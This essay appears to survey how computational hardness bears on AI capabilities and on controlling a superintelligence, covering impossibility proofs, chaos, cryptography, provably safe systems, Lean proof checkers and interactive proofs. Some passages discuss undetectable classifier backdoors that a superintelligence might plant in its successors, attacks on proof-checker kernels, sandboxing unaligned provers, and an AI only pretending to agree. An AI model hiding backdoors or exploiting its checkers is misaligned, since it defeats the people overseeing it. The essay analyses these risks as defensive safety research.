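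Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A that fits in a given amount of memory. For each s, let B_s be the set of behaviors that count as human-like, out of a set B of all possible behaviors. The program has to satisfy

Pr [ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a random situation and |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may be as small as 1 divided by a fixed power of n. If half of all behaviors are acceptable and ε(n) = 1/n, a program for 1,000-bit situations has to be right only 50.1% of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts.

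The proof uses Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 theorem about predicting a single bit y from an input x, given randomly drawn examples (x, y). The problem guarantees that either some short, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no program of that length predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task could tell them apart, by running the method several times on the examples, testing each resulting program on fresh ones, and checking whether the best program beats chance.

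If NP problems are hard even for algorithms that make random choices, Dr. Ingenia's task has no efficient solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems made in the next few decades will be "decoys" that differ from people in exponentially many situations. They also argue that building the mind in pieces cannot help, because joining the pieces would be intractable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. In the proof, the examples may come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behavior is one particular distribution with a great deal of structure. For example, a record of human chess moves follows the rules of chess. The theorem shows that every efficient learner fails on some distribution, a result known in outline since Valiant's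 work in the 1980s, but it doesn't show that learners fail on human behavior.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behavior with other tasks. The mathematics would be the same for labeling photographs, yet neural networks have learned to classify those in ImageNet, a standard collection. It would also be the same for deciding whether an image's average brightness is above the midpoint, which is trivial to learn. By the same reasoning, every satisfiability formula would be intractable because the general problem is NP-complete, yet formulas with two variables per clause are easy to solve.

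Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, such as encrypting a message with paper and a secret key, and that no efficient learner could predict the result. Guerzhoy answers that leaving the key out of the data makes the problem unnatural. Another person could not predict the encrypted message either, so a machine that failed to predict it would be no less human-like. And if the data included the person's written steps, the task might become much easier, as it did for Magen and colleagues' neuron.

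A valid proof would need a mathematical definition of human behavior, which nobody has. It would also have to rule out learners with built-in assumptions that suit the task, such as image networks that look for the same pattern in every part of a picture. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible, and no finite test can contradict a theorem about n growing without limit. But the theorem sets such a low standard that current language models meet it on ordinary text. They predict a person's next word far more often than random guessing would, which suggests that human writing is not among the hard distributions.

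Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on computational hardness. They argue that brains and their surroundings are complex systems that no achievable model can capture, and that contaminated and badly designed tests exaggerate what AI can do. Their warning about tests is fair, but it doesn't apply to a new theorem with a machine-checked proof. Their main argument assumes that matching human abilities requires a model of how humans produce them, but OpenAI's system found the exponent of matrix multiplication without a model of a mathematician's brain.

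### Plans that depend on prediction

Some arguments concern what a superintelligence could do by thought alone. Suppose its plan needs a material or organism that has never existed, and it must get the design right without experiments. If predicting how the design would behave takes an infeasible amount of computation, the plan fails, however intelligent the superintelligence is.

Semiconductors are a good test because physicists know the equation that governs them. Solving it exactly becomes impractical as the number of electrons grows. On a grid with K points in each direction, describing the state of N electrons takes K^(3N) numbers. With K = 10, one electron takes 1,000 numbers and ten electrons take 10³⁰. Physicists therefore use approximations, most often density functional theory, which tracks only how densely the electrons fill each region. The density takes 1,000 numbers on the same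 grid, however many electrons there are, but physicists have to guess one term in the energy formula.

The guess can cause large errors. A semiconductor's band gap, the range of energies its electrons cannot have, determines the color of an LED and the light a solar cell absorbs. The simpler versions of the theory predict a gap of about 0.6 electronvolts for silicon, but the measured value is 1.1. Better approximations exist but take more computation, and an AI may find even better ones, as AlphaFold did for proteins. No theorem shows how close a feasible approximation can get.

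But anyone with a sample of the material can shine light on it and measure the gap directly. Biologists can avoid even more computation. In the 1990s Frances Arnold developed a way to improve enzymes without predicting how any mutation will change their shape. The method is to make random mutations, test the results, keep the best and repeat.

Experiments also take time, because a crystal or a colony of cells grows at its own pace, and they require laboratory equipment that other people may notice. These constraints support the claim that hardness slows a superintelligence down, but they don't make the goal impossible. A better designer also needs fewer trials. *10 quick takes about AGI* gives the example of engines and processors, which people designed although evolution never produced them in billions of years.

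### Chaos and long-range plans

Experiments help less with predicting one-time events, such as next month's weather or the outcome of a war. Many such events arise from chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, calculated in 2023 that each bounce in an idealized pinball machine multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about 5. An initial uncertainty the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, grows to more than two centimeters after 12 bounces, so the ball could be on either side of the next obstacle.

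Predicting the ball's path resembles running a 2ⁿ algorithm in that large improvements bring small gains. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. A better algorithm could not double the number of predictable bounces, however, because the limit comes from a lack of information. Unlimited computation would be enough to factor a public key, which contains all the information needed, but it would not predict the ball's hundredth bounce, because nobody can measure the ball's position precisely enough.

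Yet good players keep a pinball in play for a long time. They watch the ball and hit it when it comes near a flipper, so they only need to predict its path perhaps a second ahead. Gwern cites a similar idea attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Chaos limits plans that nobody can adjust along the way, but a planner that can keep observing and acting has less need to predict far ahead.

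Barak and Edelman argue more carefully, from the premise that beyond some horizon the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule. Superior intelligence would therefore help most with short-term work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Since people will have AI systems for that work, Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over people who use such systems. They imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing with one that has AI engineers and a human chief executive, and doubt that the first would dominate.

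Barak and Edelman argue that success in leadership doesn't depend mainly on processing information, and they cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored 1.2 above and earned a third as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average. But executives' scores rise with company size in the same data. The scores also all fall within the human range, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

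Training is another obstacle. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of hitting a dead end, a learner that gets feedback only after 100 steps will complete the plan about once in 38,000 attempts. In chess a program can return to an earlier position and try again, which is rarely possible in business or politics. But real projects provide feedback along the way, and AI systems have managed longer tasks since Barak and Edelman wrote, when GPT-3 was a leading language model. Claude's attack on HAWK took about 60 hours, still far short of the years of planning they had in mind.

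The main weakness in their argument is that a long-term advantage doesn't require long-term prediction. Money, computing power and allies are useful in almost any future, so an agent that gains a little more of them each month gets stronger without foreseeing how it will use them. Chess players do the same when they win a pawn long before they can see a checkmate.

The line between short-term and long-term work is also less clear than the argument needs. A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of Richard Hamilton, who laid out a program for proving the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman completed years later. An AI scientist would have to plan over such periods too. The human partner may also stop contributing. Barak and Edelman themselves note that teams of people and chess engines used to beat engines alone, but that the people have probably become superfluous. They present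 their claims as more likely true than false, but unproved.

### Asymptotic theorems and fixed-length keys

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues, against Naam, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do. NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow, but a superintelligence would face specific instances of specific sizes. It might find a regularity in an instance, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem. So a proof that the general problem is hard would not show that any given plan is infeasible.

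This argument is right about most uses of NP-hardness in debates about AI, including the claim that a plan must fail because one of its steps is an NP-hard problem. But it is too broad as a claim about complexity theory, which also covers randomized algorithms, approximation, typical inputs and circuits of a fixed size. The best counterexample is cryptography, where people deliberately generate instances with no regularities to exploit. An almost correct answer is usually worthless, and making a new hard instance takes a fraction of a second. AES-128, a cipher of one fixed size, has withstood more than two decades of published attacks.

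In an example from the post that illustrates both sides, a language model is given text containing a hash value and has to predict the input that produced it. The model might not have to invert the hash function, because it could look for where the value came from. The value in the post is the hash of the first Bitcoin block, whose contents have been public since 2009. If the value were instead the hash of a fresh random 256-bit string, the model would have nothing to look up.

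No theorem guarantees that AES will stay secure, and the 2026 attacks on other schemes show that confidence based on failed attempts to break a scheme can be misplaced. But one cipher that stays secure is enough to refute the objection that hardness never matters for instances of a fixed size.

In the comments on the post, its author accepts that some cryptography will probably be too hard for even a superintelligence to break, but doubts that this would protect anyone, because a machine that could physically take people and their computers apart would not need to crack their keys. Whether this objection holds depends on what the machine could do without the keys.

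Hardness can also work against people, because it protects whoever sets the problem. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it. Anyone with the secret key can then change almost any input slightly to get a chosen answer, and no efficient tester who can only run the classifier will find such an input. If a superintelligence trained its successors, the same hardness could keep people from discovering backdoors it had hidden in them.

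## Which limits people could rely on against a superintelligence

People who cannot find a hidden backdoor by testing could instead demand a proof that there isn't one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a plan for controlling superintelligence on this idea in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is mathematically impossible, and that a simple program can check any proof a machine offers.

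### Provably safe systems

The plan has four steps: discover the algorithms a task needs, specify what the program must and must not do, write the program, and prove that it meets the specification. AI may help with all four, but people keep control of the specification, and AI may not write the proof checker. Each program comes with its proof, and computer chips will not run a program without one. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would work only after receiving a proof that the result is safe.

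Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these programs not to be neural networks, because networks look too messy to verify easily. Instead, they expect a network to discover a method and AI to convert it into ordinary code. Some properties of a trained model may be infeasible for anyone to verify.

They also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it, which a superintelligence might find. This is right in principle, but a system can be safe and still have no proof short enough to write down. For some designs, the shortest proof may be nearly as long as a check of every possible state.

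In 2023, two of the hardest steps were writing verified programs and writing the proofs. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, and the specification is now the harder part. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

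### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a mathematical model, and the world may differ from the model. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check every reachable state of a computer system for landing the Perseverance rover. This ruled out certain design errors, but not a parachute failure or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

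The DNA machine is a harder case because its specification has to define harm, and its model has to predict what a new sequence would do in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes of a minimal bacterium's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect proof, the owner would still have to make sure that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof.

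Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Knowing the laws helps little when solving the equations takes too much computation, as it does for electrons in semiconductors. The point about design is stronger, because a machine that accepts only sequences signed by a licensed laboratory can be verified without a model of the human body. But the guarantee is weaker, since the laboratory could make a mistake. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers promise too much.

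The specification can also be wrong. Suppose it requires only that a sorting program output a list in increasing order. A program that always outputs an empty list satisfies this. A superintelligence cannot prove a falsehood, but it can prove that this program meets the specification, and people may misunderstand that to mean the program sorts its input.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives an example of a misstated theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers with n at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The mistake is fairly safe because nobody can prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous because Lean will accept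 its proof.

Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Reading a formal statement can also take a lot of work. The formal classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups.

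### Checking a proof without understanding it

The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can require an enormous search. A checker only has to read the proof once and confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line checker for the Metamath system that runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

A prover can shorten its search by splitting a theorem into smaller claims, but the checker does the same work however the prover found the proof. The check also doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other hardness assumption. Even if P = NP and proofs were easy to find, false statements would still have no proofs, as long as the axioms are consistent.

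The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that people can check mathematics they don't understand. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the conjecture for many years, found OpenAI's paper "impossible to read" without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release. But the theorem came with a Lean certificate, which Xie notes covers the full statement and also proves from scratch several older theorems that the argument uses. Mathematicians could therefore have good reason to believe the result before they knew why it was true. Three papers in the same release that had no Lean code were retracted because of a sign error.

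A certificate supports the formal theorem, but it doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow does not match the written proof. The Lean proof can be correct even if the written argument has a gap, but a reader who wants to learn the method needs a correct paper.

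A superintelligence might also attack the checker. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every step of a proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes a bug that let the kernel accept a false proof in July 2026. An outdated version of an independent checker also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a newer checker that comes with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to.

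The Lean reference manual recommends extra precautions for proofs from an unaligned AI. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted environment, builds the proof in an isolated one, and checks it again outside the isolated environment with separate programs. Large proofs also need powerful hardware. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

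### Questioning a stronger prover

Some true statements have no known short proof. Two networks have the same shape if relabeling the points of one produces the other. That relabeling is a short proof that they match. Proving that they don't match might require ruling out every relabeling, and networks of 100 points have about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible relabelings.

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier tests a strong prover with random questions. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found one for this problem in the 1980s:

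1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. The verifier relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to identify the network the verifier chose.

Suppose one network is a ring of six points and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points, each with two links. The prover can see whether the relabeled network is in one piece, so it always answers correctly. If both networks are rings of six, a relabeled ring is equally likely to have come from either. A prover that falsely claims they differ then has a 50% chance of answering correctly in each round, so it passes 100 rounds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even unlimited intelligence doesn't improve these odds, as long as the coin tosses stay secret. The same questions work for networks too large for the verifier to compare.

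Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan later found a way to check how many solutions a logical formula has. For example, "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)" has five. As in OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one can write "a or b" as a + b − ab and multiply the clauses. Adding up the product for all four settings of x₂ and x₃ gives x₁ + 2. The prover sends this expression, and the verifier checks that its values at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, which are 2 and 3, add up to 5.

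A prover that claims there are six solutions has to send a false expression, such as 2x₁ + 2, whose values add up to 6. The verifier then picks a random number for x₁, say 10. The true expression gives 12 and the false one gives 22, so the prover has to defend the number 22 in the same way for x₂ and then x₃. At the end, the verifier puts the three random numbers into the original formula and compares the result with the prover's last claim. The verifier accepts a false claim only if a false expression equals the true one at a random number. For 1,000 clauses of three variables, with arithmetic on remainders modulo a prime near 2¹²⁸, the chance of this is about 2⁻¹¹⁶.

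Adi Shamir extended this method to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This result, IP = PSPACE, covers questions such as who wins at chess on an n by n board if the rules keep games reasonably short. But the prover still has to be able to do the calculation, so a superintelligence can't prove how many solutions a formula has unless it can count them. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) reduces the prover's work in theory by building on the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

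In the AI safety via debate proposal, AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) points out that interactive proofs apply only to mathematically precise questions, and that IP = PSPACE no longer holds when the verifier must consult human judgment as a black box. The verifier for the formula, for example, needs to know what happens when x₁ is 10. A person may be able to judge a plan with or without some feature, but cannot say how good it would be if the feature had the value 10.

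### Protections ranked by what they assume

Proof checkers protect people against false claims. People also need cryptography to keep secrets and confirm who sent a message, and cryptographic schemes differ in how much they assume.

The one-time pad needs no hardness assumption, because the encrypted text reveals only the message's length. An attacker can still alter the message, but shared random numbers let the receiver detect changes, with a small chance of error. The sender and receiver share two secret random numbers, a and b, both smaller than a large prime p. The sender writes the message as a number m below p and attaches a tag, the remainder of a × m + b on division by p. To someone who sees one message and its tag, every value of a is still equally likely, so the chance of forging a tag for a different message is 1 in p. Each new message needs new numbers.

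Hash-based signatures need only a one-way function f. In Leslie Lamport's scheme from the 1970s, the owner of a key chooses two random strings, x₀ and x₁, and publishes f(x₀) and f(x₁). The owner reveals x₀ to sign the bit 0, or x₁ to sign the bit 1. Anyone can check the signature by applying f, but forging a signature on the other bit requires inverting f. Signing a 256-bit fingerprint of a document takes 256 such pairs, so at 32 bytes per value the public key is 16 kilobytes. Each key is safe to use only once, but Ralph Merkle showed how to combine many keys under one short fingerprint.

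John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build secure signatures. If a scheme's function turns out not to be one-way, that scheme fails, but its users can switch to another function. Secure signatures are impossible only if no one-way functions exist.

Key agreement between strangers seems to need more than a one-way function. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved in 1989 that no construction can provide key agreement if it uses only a one-way function as a black box. Practical systems therefore rely on particular algebraic problems.

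| Protection | What has to be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pads and tags | The keys are random, secret and never reused | People have to share long keys in advance |
| Hash-based signatures | A function with little structure is one-way | Signatures of at least 7,856 bytes in NIST's standard |
| Encryption with unstructured lattices | Noisy equations without a special pattern are hard to solve | Public keys of 9,616 bytes in the smallest version of FrodoKEM, a leading scheme |
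| RSA, elliptic curves and structured lattices | A particular problem with rich algebraic structure is hard | Low (ML-KEM's smallest public key has 800 bytes) |

The attacks on complete schemes published in 2026 support this order, but it is only a rule of thumb, with exceptions such as MD5 and RSA. None of these schemes stops a machine from stealing a key or persuading someone to reveal it.

### Combining and replacing schemes

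Since nobody knows which assumptions will hold, CIRG advises against relying on just one and encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. For example, two computers can agree on one key with ML-KEM and another with an elliptic curve, then hash both into the key they use. In a well-designed hybrid, an attacker has to break both schemes.

If two combined cryptographic schemes each had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance that both fail would be 1%. But the failures may not be independent. For example, Shor's algorithm breaks both RSA and elliptic curves, so combining those two adds almost nothing against a large quantum computer. A superintelligence that broke one scheme would also be more likely to break the other, so 1% is too optimistic.

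CIRG also recommends that NIST and other standards bodies approve more public-key systems with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. It advises using the highest security level each application can support, and building systems so that their owners can replace a broken scheme quickly. Replacement works well for signatures, because people can stop accepting the old ones, but it doesn't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded.

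### Cryptography from undecidable problems

Zhang proposes looking for a stronger foundation for encryption in problems that no algorithm can solve in general, such as the halting problem or finding whole-number solutions to polynomial equations. A usable scheme would need a quick way to generate hard instances together with their secret solutions, and the difficulty of finding those solutions would have to keep the message hidden.

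In Zhang's example, two people share a secret string s of n bits. A public function Q computes quadratic expressions in those bits. To encrypt one bit, the sender chooses a random string r and computes b(s, r), the combination of bits from the Goldreich–Levin theorem. The sender then publishes Q(s), r, and the message bit, flipped if b is 1. If Q is one-way, the theorem implies that nobody can efficiently guess b much better than chance.

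However, s has a fixed length, so an attacker can always find a suitable string by trying at most 2ⁿ strings. Undecidability comes from allowing solutions of any size, and every practical key has a size limit. Zhang acknowledges that undecidability does not imply that Q is one-way, and presents the idea as a research program. As it stands, the example relies on an ordinary hardness assumption about quadratic equations.

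### Limits on reaching agreement

Computation limits the people who supervise a superintelligence too. Nayebi studies how many messages people and AI systems must exchange to reach agreement about a task. Each starts with its own beliefs about which of D possible situations they are in, and they share information until their estimates of some quantity, such as how good the outcome will be, differ by at most ε. They may fail with probability δ. For one person, one AI and one task, the number of messages needed is at most about

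D + 1/(ε²δ²),

ignoring constant factors. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the situation, D is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which shows that no method can avoid the slowdown when the number of tasks or participants is exponential. These results assume perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power. For participants with limited computation and noisy messages, Nayebi's method takes exponentially longer.

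The bounds are for the general case, and real tasks may be easier. Aaronson had earlier proved that when two participants start with the same beliefs, about 1/(δε²) messages are enough, however large D is. That is about 1,000 messages when ε and δ are both 0.1. People and AI systems won't start with identical beliefs, but they can choose tasks with fewer relevant possibilities. Nayebi's results also assume that the participants are trying to agree, so they don't show how long it would take to detect an AI that is only pretending to.
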